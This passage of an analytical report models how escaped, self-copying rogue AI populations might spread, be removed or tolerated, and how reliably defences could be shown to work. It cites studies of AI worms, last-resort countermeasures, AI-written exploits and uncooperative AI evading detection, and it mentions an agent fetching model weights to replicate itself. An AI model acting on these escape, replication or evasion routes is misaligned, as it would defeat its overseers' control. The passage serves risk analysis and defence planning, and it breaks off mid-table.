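The value of u depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose that, during an outbreak, defenders succeed in removing the population at a rate of r a year, and final failure happens at a rate of f a year. The chance that failure comes first is

u = f/(f + r)

If removal takes a month on average, r is 12, and a u of 2% implies an f of about 0.24. The hazard is then very high, but only for about a month every five years. If removal took a year instead and the population were just as dangerous, u would rise to about 20%, and the chance of surviving the century would fall from 67% to about 3%.

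In this example, being able to remove an established rogue population cuts the risk per outbreak to a fiftieth, but that alone does not make permanent survival possible. The model also treats r and f as constant, which is too simple because a growing population becomes harder to remove and more dangerous.

### Why removal can't wait

If each copy takes about the same effort to find and delete, the cost of removing them all doubles whenever the population does.

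Suppose the population grows at a rate of g a day and defenders can remove at most C copies a day. A population of N copies gains about g × N a day and loses at most C, so it can shrink only if N is below C/g. Above that size, defenders working at full capacity can only slow its growth. The table shows when the population reaches that size if it starts from one copy and defenders do nothing until then.

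| Copies defenders can remove per day | Doubling time | Largest population they can reverse | Latest day to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 days | about 29,000 | 30 |
| 20,000 | 2 days | about 58,000 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2 days | about 290,000 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 4 days | about 58,000 | 63 |

Ten times the capacity to delete copies gives defenders less than an extra week, while halving the growth rate gives them more than an extra month. Early in an outbreak, blocking the routes by which copies spread therefore helps more than hiring more people to delete them. This limit applies mainly to work that people must do machine by machine, because an automatic software update can remove the same share of copies from a large population as from a small one.

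A laboratory experiment gives a rough idea of possible growth rates. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials on their closed network of 33 machines with the AI-driven worm mentioned earlier. After seven days, the worm had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, which implies an average doubling time of about 1.6 days. Growth was easier because the researchers had given every machine a known type of weakness, but it also slowed as the worm ran out of machines to infect.

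At that pace, a population grows about twentyfold in a week. In a crisis exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants advised the US president on how to respond to a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that rogue AI agents were responsible until the second turn, set about a week later. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists identifying the attacker as a key need for shaping an international response. The organisers chose the one-week delay, so it doesn't measure how long identification would really take, but a delay that long would use up much of the time in the table.

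### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world or was about to. It considers three options that might have global reach and that one country might carry out alone at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The attack could therefore cripple the power grid but leave many of the target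 computers intact. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the largest network providers withdraw the routes that traffic follows, but many of those providers are abroad. It could more easily disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some.

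Shutting down the internet would severely damage finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete the copies, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track down its copies and delete them. Defenders could run a hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever computers it could find. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to beat it, and would then be hard to control. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and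 use it. Without a switch, defenders might remove the rogue AI but be left with vermin they can't control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, although AI tools look somewhat more promising than the other two. The paper recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and emphasizes prevention most. Its assessment of the three options applies to the hardest case. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which it says would probably be better if defenders could identify specific targets. So u might be low while a population is still concentrated in a few places, and close to 1 if a very capable AI has spread worldwide.

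Defenders might also be unable to tell whether they had succeeded. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) considers autonomous cyberweapons that spread copies or pieces of a model across many networks. Defenders would have to find every fragment, and with billions of potentially vulnerable devices online, "certainty may never come". Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow connections make it hard to run one model across scattered machines, but they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve.

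They also recommend ways to limit the damage from an AI that nobody can remove. Operators can divide critical networks into segments, keep manual controls for water and power systems, and store important records on paper or in other non-digital forms. In the three-state model, these measures lower f instead of raising r, so they help even when removal fails.

### Conficker

Self-copying software has already survived a long international effort to remove it. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, because many owners had not installed the patch. It infected an estimated 500,000 computers in its first month, according to The Week's *The last word*, and eventually more than 10 million, according to Bekker's *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (2019).

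Defenders against the Conficker worm faced the same asymmetry as in the argument about AI. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how infected machines tried to contact 250 new domain names every day to collect instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one, while an alliance of companies and researchers had to block all of them, every day. In March 2009, the alliance twice made small errors, and the worm's creators regained control of some of the machines. They installed a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between machines.

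The attackers had been lucky twice, but the defenders' loss was not final. In April, the attackers used the worm to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud. The alliance kept the attackers from controlling most of the infected machines, and the attackers eventually abandoned them.

Removing the worm from those machines was much harder. Asghari and colleagues found that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a median of 37% a year across 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At that rate, cleaning the last one would have taken about 30 more years. Bekker gives an estimate of up to 500,000 for 2019, about five times what a steady 37% decline would have left, although the two estimates may not be comparable. CyberScoop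 (2017) reports a higher figure of 2,564,618 from the security company Trend Micro, but this counts successful infections over the year, not machines infected at one time.

The decline may have been slow partly because few people were trying hard. National centres set up to help clean infected computers had no visible effect on the rate of decline, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers thought a neutralised worm wasn't worth the expense of removing. Mirai, which infects internet-connected household devices, was removed much faster at one medium-sized provider. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* found that quarantining and notifying infected customers there removed 92% of infections within 14 days, while emails alone had no observable effect. If removal at that speed were possible everywhere, it would outpace a population that doubled every four days, but not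 one that doubled as fast as Guan and colleagues' worm.

Conficker is a limited guide to rogue AI because it could not improve without its authors. Dark Reading quotes Tim Rains, a Microsoft security director, as saying that no new variants had appeared for about two and a half years. The worm didn't learn from failed attacks, earn money or find new flaws. By contrast, Guan and colleagues' worm works out a new attack for each target, and it used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. It also runs on stolen computing power and has no central channel for defenders to seize, so the method that neutralised Conficker would not work on it.

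Other defences would still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing flaws all cut off the AI worm's routes. The worm also depends on scarcer hardware than Conficker, which could run on an ordinary PC. If defenders cleaned all the machines with chips that can run its model, the remaining copies would have no model to plan their attacks.

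### Living with a weak population

Defenders could also decide to tolerate a rogue population, as many internet providers may have done with Conficker. A population can keep spreading without taking over every computer. *AgentWorm* (2026) models an attack that passes between connected AI agents, and in the model the number of infected agents levels off when removals balance new infections.

The simplest model of this kind shows what sets the level. Suppose rogue copies already occupy a fraction x of the computers they could use, so that only 1 − x of their copying attempts find a free one. If λ is the copying rate on empty computers and μ is the removal rate, growth stops when λ(1 − x) equals μ. Since R is λ/μ, this gives

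x = 1 − 1/R

Rogue copies end up on half of the suitable computers if R is 2, 17% if it is 1.2, and 1% if it is 1.01. Defenders can therefore keep the population small even if they can't push R below 1, but only if they never stop removing copies. *AgentWorm* projects that about 95% of agents would end up infected under sporadic monitoring, even if all the agents ran on the most resistant model it tested.

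The best reason to tolerate a small population is that eradicating it might be more dangerous. Suppose a suppressed population has a 0.05% chance of causing final failure each year, and an internet shutdown drastic enough to eliminate it has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. With these invented numbers, the shutdown reduces the total risk only if the population would otherwise last more than about 20 years. Defenders might reasonably wait for a safer method.

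Tolerating a rogue population makes sense only if f is tiny, because tolerance leaves the world in the established state all year round. At 0.05% a year, the chance of final failure over a century is about 5%. The earlier example used a rate of 0.24 a year, which was bearable when the established state lasted a month at a time. If that state were permanent, the same rate would make the chance of surviving 20 years less than 1%.

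The main objection to tolerating a rogue population is that it would keep producing better variants. A lineage with an R of 0.9 produces about ten copies on average before dying out, which limits its chances to change. Suppose defenders hold a population steady at 10,000 copies, each lasting ten days. That population produces 365,000 new copies a year, as many as 36,500 of the failed lineages would produce. If one new copy in a billion became a variant that could cause final failure, the yearly risk would be about 0.04%. If it were one in a million, the yearly risk would be about 31%.

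A rogue AI population might be able to improve without evolving. In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. The agent was fetching the same model, but a rogue AI could use the same method to install a more capable one whenever a developer published its weights. The rogue AI would risk handing its computers to a successor that didn't share its goals, which might discourage some AIs from trying.

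Other attackers can also exploit machines that nobody has cleaned. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's victims with those of GameoverZeus, a more recent and serious threat, and found that about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus also had Conficker. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day, which is still high because each program had infected only a small share of internet users. Conficker may not have caused the later infections, but its presence showed that a machine was poorly protected. A tolerated rogue AI would similarly occupy the computers that are easiest for the next one to take.

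These problems would matter less if f stayed constant. At 0.05% a year, the chance of final failure would take nearly 1,400 years to reach 50%. If f started at 0.05% and doubled every five years, the chance would reach 50% in about 38 years. Which case is more realistic depends on whether defences improve as fast as the models a rogue population can obtain.

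## Does the capability needed for a catastrophic escape rise as defensive AI improves?

An AI that could do irreversible damage today might be nearly harmless in ten years, because defenders will have better AI by then. The *catastrophe threshold* is the lowest capability at which an escaped AI could cause irreversible disaster despite the defences of its time. It rises as defences improve, but the AIs that might escape are also becoming more capable, so the yearly risk falls only if the threshold rises faster than their capability. The threshold is probably rising in computer security, though perhaps no faster than AI capability, and in biology it may barely be rising.

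### The margin has to widen

Let K be the catastrophe threshold and C the capability of an AI that escapes, measured on the same scale. The margin is K − C. In principle, an escape can be catastrophic only if C is at least K, but nobody can measure either precisely, so a wider margin makes disaster less likely without ruling it out. The margin is one of the main influences on s, the share of missed escapes that end in final failure.

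If K and C rise at the same speed, the margin stays the same, and with a steady supply of escapes, so does the yearly risk. Defenders could improve their technology every year, never fall behind, and still be certain to fail eventually.

Suppose the risk is 1% a year and halves with each extra month of margin (the amount AI improves in a month). If the margin widens by one month every year, the risk halves every year and totals about 2% over the whole future. Much slower widening could also make permanent survival possible, because in this example the yearly risks still add up to a finite total if the margin grows by slightly more than one month each time the elapsed time doubles.

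### How far behind the frontier a rogue AI would be

If a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) escapes, it is already as capable as the best models and may be better than anything most defenders can use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself.

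Open-weight models are months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. The best of them on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lagged by 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo by 177. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its own index of overall capability.

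The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and a model released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry reports a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

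The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have used in training. Public benchmarks may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

A rogue AI that has to run on ordinary computers would be further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics chips lag the frontier by a year or less.

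It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would make up their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. But Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, and Epoch AI put the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

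A rogue lineage that never improves falls further behind the frontier every month. One that installs each new open-weight model as soon as developers publish it stays a few months behind. One that does its own research gains on the frontier only if it progresses faster than the leading companies, which have far more computing power.

### An example with deployment delays

This example uses Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months as the growth rate of frontier AI, and its other numbers are invented. Suppose an escaped AI can cause a disaster only if it can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the defenders' deployed AI can. Frontier AI would improve by that factor in about three months.

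Suppose also that defenders take D months to deploy AI as good as the frontier, so their deployed AI is D months behind it. The threshold is three months of progress above their deployed AI, so an escaped AI is below the threshold if it trails the frontier by more than D − 3 months.

| Escaped AI | Months behind the frontier | If deployment takes 2 months | If it takes 6 months | If it takes 12 months |
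|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 0 | 1 month below the threshold | 3 months above | 9 months above |
| Open-weight model | 4 | 5 months below | 1 month below | 5 months above |
| Model on a consumer chip | 12 | 13 months below | 9 months below | 3 months below |

With a six-month delay, an open-weight model is just below the threshold, but an escaped frontier model is well above it. If the escaped model never improves, the threshold rises past it after three months, so defenders need to contain it only until then rather than forever. A self-improving lineage could stay dangerous for longer. If a lineage starts a month below the threshold and improves one and a half times as fast as the frontier, it passes the threshold after two months. It never passes the threshold if it improves only half as fast as the frontier.

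Faster AI progress can put defenders in danger even if they are no slower than before. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months, a factor of 1.5 would represent only about 1.6 months of progress. If deployment still took six months, the threshold would be about 4.4 months behind the frontier, so an open-weight model that had remained four months behind would now be above it.

The example also leaves out the number of copies each side can run. A company can run thousands of copies of its best model, whereas an escaped copy has to find computers to run on. That would raise the threshold for a single escaped model, at least until it acquired a lot of computing power.

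### The defenders' head start

The main reason to expect the threshold to rise is that the companies with the most computing power usually discover new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this through two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* lets more people build a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* lets anyone with a fixed budget build a better model. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead as others reach their earlier level.

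A dangerous capability therefore appears first in a few companies and spreads later. Before it spreads, those companies can use their stronger models to find weaknesses and build defences. Pilz and colleagues add that even if the leading companies' models stop getting usefully better, those companies can run more copies, or faster ones, than their opponents.

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can foresee that a capability will soon be widely available, and ends when it is. Toner argues that trying to stop the spread permanently would fail, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, and a ban would need ever more intrusive surveillance. Toner argues that governments should instead use the buffer to make society more resilient. They could help infrastructure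 companies rework their security, build the best models' skills into widely used defensive software, and stockpile protective equipment against pandemics.

Toner's plan is to raise the threshold K before C reaches it. If K stays fixed, ever cheaper models will eventually exceed it. A buffer helps only if defenders have time to act, and Toner warns that very fast progress might leave them too little.

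Toner's argument is about people misusing AI and explicitly excludes the risk that AI itself takes over. People have successfully adapted to many new tools used by other people, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The exclusion fits escaped frontier models well, because defenders may have no buffer to adapt in if a model escapes soon after training. Toner's argument applies better to rogue AIs built on open-weight models, since defenders will already have seen similar capabilities in closed models.

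Pilz and colleagues also identify conditions in which a head start fails. If extra capability stops being useful beyond some point, smaller developers catch up. Some technologies may favour attackers so strongly that better defensive models don't help. Leading developers could also lose some of their lead by slowing down to make their models safe. If the strongest models are hard to control, defenders may be unable to use them, and the ability to build such models will still spread.

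### Does AI speed up repairs more than attacks?

Most of the evidence comes from computer security. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* found that when both sides invest more in finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

As a simplified case, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. This is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, 9 again when p is 90%, and about 1 when p is 99%. If AI eventually lets both sides find nearly every flaw, attackers will have almost none left to use.

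That result assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, immediately and on every machine. But repairs take time to reach users. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the software before and after a repair to find the flaw, then attack machines that haven't installed the new version.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI speeds up turning security patches into attacks. They gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 18 patches from the Firefox browser, and it wrote working attacks for eight in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, but users would have waited 18 days for the patched version. The tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, so a real attack would have needed further steps.

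They also gave the model 21 patches to the Windows kernel, without the source code. It produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight attacks before any of those devices received the update.

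This skill soon spread beyond the closed models, so its adaptation buffer lasted only months. On 29 October 2026, less than five months after Anthropic published these results, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users could install the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Attackers are also moving quickly outside the laboratory. They exploited one flaw 20 hours after disclosure and another in under 10 hours, according to a Google report cited by Digital Today, though these cases alone don't show that AI was responsible. Lower prices will let attackers make more attempts. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

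AI speeds up only part of the defenders' work. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often have to test a repair in case it crashes their systems, and that many repairs mean taking a system offline. Medical devices and industrial controls can take even longer to repair, because their operators may have to wait for fixed maintenance periods. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's article that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

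Defenders have ways to speed up. Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a further stage in which organisations use AI to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor.

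Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws is a more durable defense than repairing them faster. Developers can rewrite critical programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, such as Rust, or add protections that block a whole class of attacks. These changes would raise the threshold even against attackers who write exploits instantly, but they would not protect the many older devices that nobody updates or replaces.

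Researchers disagree about whether AI will ultimately help attackers or defenders more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American defence think tank CNAS, concludes that AI has traditionally helped defenders but that frontier AI may help attackers more, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. A related report from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, finds no single answer.

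The 2026 evidence shows that AI has sped up attacks on known flaws more than it has sped up installing patches. It doesn't show that attackers will keep this advantage, because none of these tests measured how many flaws AI removed before anyone could exploit them. The capability needed for a catastrophic escape could be rising for well-maintained software and falling for devices that rarely receive updates.

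### Whether the defenders' AI stays cooperative

A head start helps only if the defenders' own AI does what they want. The EleutherAI model mentioned earlier examines this condition. It divides the work AI does to build future AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Cooperative work tends to produce successors that help with oversight. Uncooperative work, meaning behaviour that a thorough later audit would flag, tends to produce successors that behave the same way.

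A simplified version shows how the two pools compete. Let x be the uncooperative share of the work and k the leakage, the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI. Let O be the fraction of uncooperative work that developers detect and correct. If both pools reproduce equally well, corrected work becomes cooperative, and human work is too small a share to matter, the uncooperative share in the next generation is

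(1 − O) × [k × (1 − x) + x]

The share stops changing when this equals x, which gives

x = k(1 − O)/[O + k(1 − O)]

If k is 6%, roughly EleutherAI's estimate, and O is 20%, the uncooperative share settles at about 19%. Doubling O to 40% lowers the share to about 8%, and halving k instead lowers it to about 11%. If uncooperative AI reproduces v times as effectively as cooperative AI, a small pool of it grows by itself when v × (1 − O) is above 1, much as a rogue lineage grows when its R is above 1. At an O of 20%, an advantage of just over 25% is enough.

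In EleutherAI's full model, uncooperative AI also develops ways to evade detection, and some corrections destroy work instead of redirecting it. Starting from 5%, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% on the central estimates, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. About 35% of the simulated futures end well. Any one of the following changes would bring the share below 10% on the central path:

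- Leakage is about half the estimate.
- Uncooperative AI is about 30% worse at reproducing itself than cooperative AI.
- Developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring.
- Developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

Even if developers fix problems extremely quickly, the uncooperative share stays near 8%, because they can't fix what they haven't detected. More leakage than estimated, or an effective growth strategy on the uncooperative side, leads to takeover more readily than better evasion does.

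These numbers are rough. EleutherAI treats all measured misbehaviour as if later models inherited it, which it acknowledges isn't true today. If they inherited only a tenth of it, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. EleutherAI also assumes that developers never change their policy in response to bad results, and that uncooperative AIs don't directly sabotage cooperative ones.

The model undermines the assumption that stronger defensive AI always raises the capability needed for a catastrophic escape, although it doesn't cover escapes or calculate that threshold. AI could do a quarter of the work on a defensive system and make that system harder to oversee. The defenders might then have a more capable system but a lower threshold. An escaped frontier model makes this problem worse because the defenders may be relying on copies of the same model.

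### The weakest route sets the threshold

Defences also have to improve in every domain that an AI could use to cause a disaster. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Barten and Martin estimated the balance in each domain as it stood in 2025. They call their assessments speculative.

| Domain | Balance in 2025 | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
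| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection, vaccines made in many places |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws, self-replication | Automatic repairs, mathematical proofs that code is correct |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda at scale | Checking claims, tracing where content came from |
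| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to one person | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, faster response, stronger infrastructure |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways of earning money | Aligned AI that takes the opportunities first |

Defenders can't update the human immune system as they can software. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that even a very capable AI for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a weaker one. Barten and Martin suggest vaccines that spread from person to person, but doubt whether they would be legal or acceptable to the public.

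Law constrains defenders in other domains too. Barten and Martin argue that an aligned defensive AI has to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does, while a rogue AI can steal money and break into computers. If the rogue AI's owner objects, perhaps only an official police AI could intervene, and only after the rogue AI had broken a law in the right jurisdiction. If an AI could take over by legal means, the police would have no grounds to act. Governments could relax these limits, but that would mean giving up some privacy and some human control over the defence.

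Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" is that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then strong defences everywhere else don't help. This is true almost by definition, and the hard question is which domains would be enough. Their own example of an attack has several steps in different domains. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and fires the weapon.

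An attack succeeds only if the AI can manage every step, so the hardest step sets the capability it needs. The AI can also choose its route, so the easiest complete route sets the overall threshold for catastrophe. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a biological attack requires a skill of 60 to obtain materials, 50 to persuade a laboratory worker and 40 to design the pathogen. The attack then requires 60. If defenders raise the first step to 80 by screening DNA orders, the attack requires 80, even though people are no more resistant to the disease. But if an attack on power grids requires 70, the overall threshold rises only to 70.

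Defenders can therefore raise the threshold even in a domain where they can't improve every defence. Measures such as DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment don't depend on winning a race between AI models. But some routes may have no step that gets much harder over time. If such a route exists, better computer security raises the overall threshold only until that route becomes the easiest.

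Suppose the defenders' computer security improves as fast as frontier models do, but one biological route requires a fixed level of capability that frontier models will reach in 24 months. An escaped frontier model could use that route in 24 months, an open-weight model four months behind could use it in 28, and a model on a consumer chip could use it in 36. Better computer security would not change these dates unless it blocked a step on that route.

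## How could anyone know that the defence is reliable enough?

Defenders might build a system that misses only 1 escape in 100,000, the standard in the earlier example of 100 escapes a year, and still be unable to show that it is that reliable. Failures this rare would almost never appear in an ordinary track record, and much of the other evidence that engineers use for aircraft isn't available for AI.

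### The rule of three

Suppose the defence has stopped n escapes in a row. If it misses each escape with probability q, and misses are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − q)^n, or roughly exp(−nq), which is 5% when q is about 3/n. A defence with a higher miss rate would stop all n escapes less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

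To support a claim that their miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, defenders need about 300,000 interceptions without a miss. At 100 escapes a year, that would take 3,000 years. One miss raises the number of interceptions needed to about 470,000. OpenAI's 80 or so reported losses of control could at best show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 27.

More escapes wouldn't let defenders show sooner that they are reliable enough. Twice as many escapes a year would double the evidence, but it would also halve the miss rate defenders could tolerate. To show a 90% chance of survival, the clean record has to be nearly 30 times as long as the period ahead, however many AIs escape each year.

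### What a clean record can support

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If its failure rate is constant and nobody had any idea beforehand what that rate was, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

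t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is a half, so a clean record gives only an even chance of an equally long clean future. This is because a system that fails once a century on average still has a 37% chance of getting through any particular century without a failure, so 100 clean years can't rule out that failure rate.

By this formula, a policing regime that has gone 100 years without a failure has a 90% chance of lasting another 11 years and a 9% chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need 900 years without a failure to have a 90% chance of lasting another century. Under the rule of three, it would need nearly 3,000 years, because that rule requires 95% confidence in the failure rate itself. Littlewood and Strigini note that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten.

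Someone who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that prior trust. If engineers test a program for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, they essentially have to believe that before they start.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

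Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the common faults show up early and leave the rare ones to be found. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last fault they needed to remove to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Similarly, defenders against rogue AI would probably soon close the routes that many AIs try but learn nothing about the route that only one in 100,000 would find.

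Repairs also weaken the old evidence, because any repair can introduce a new fault. If a new generation of models, or a major change to the defenders' software, arrives every six months, defenders see only 50 escapes under each set of conditions. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, unless defenders can justify carrying evidence over from earlier versions. Even after safely containing ten generations of models, a company would have about an 8% chance of failing with the eleventh, according to Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which follows Laplace's rule.

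### Why aviation can use one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours is a sensible target. Littlewood and Strigini note that, for each critical system, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But nobody tests a new aircraft for a billion hours before it carries passengers.

Engineers instead calculate the figure by measuring how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, then working out how often enough of them would fail together to make the whole system fail. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Well-tested theories of materials and forces support these calculations, and engineers can make a part stronger than it needs to be. They also change designs in small steps,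 so most of a new aircraft's design has already been used for years in older aircraft.

These calculations mostly leave out design mistakes. The software certification guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical limit, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. Developers had to follow good practice instead. According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the regulator could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

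Jetliners have nevertheless turned out to be about as safe as the calculations predicted. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that such predictions can't work in principle and attributes their success to practices peculiar to aviation, which don't carry over to nuclear reactors. One of these is a reluctance to innovate. A review of Downer's later book, quoted in *How to De-Bollocks Cryptography?* (Chkoreff, 2024), says the industry has built essentially the same jetliner for 70 years.

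A defence against rogue AI would lack most of these supports. Materials science can predict when a wing will break, but no theory predicts when a model will evade a monitor. Software has no obvious equivalent of a stronger wing, because it tends to fail on unusual combinations of events, not under excessive load. AI developers replace their designs every few months. Airlines can lose an aircraft, find the cause and repair the rest of the fleet, but defenders cannot learn from a final failure.

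A rogue AI also differs from the weather that aircraft face, because it can study the defence and look for the one situation that nobody tested. Its attempts are therefore not a random sample. The one-in-a-billion figure covers failures of the aircraft and excludes hijackers and bombs, which are aviation's closest equivalent to a rogue AI.

### Layers that fail together

Defenders could try to reach 1 in 100,000 by combining several less reliable layers. AI companies already use layered defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth", with containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections after release.

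If two layers each miss 1 escape in 1,000 and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 in a million. But if 5% of each layer's misses have a common cause that defeats both, those misses alone produce a joint miss rate of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. The table is based on the assumption that a common cause always defeats every layer.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate, two layers | Joint miss rate, three layers |
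|---|---|---|
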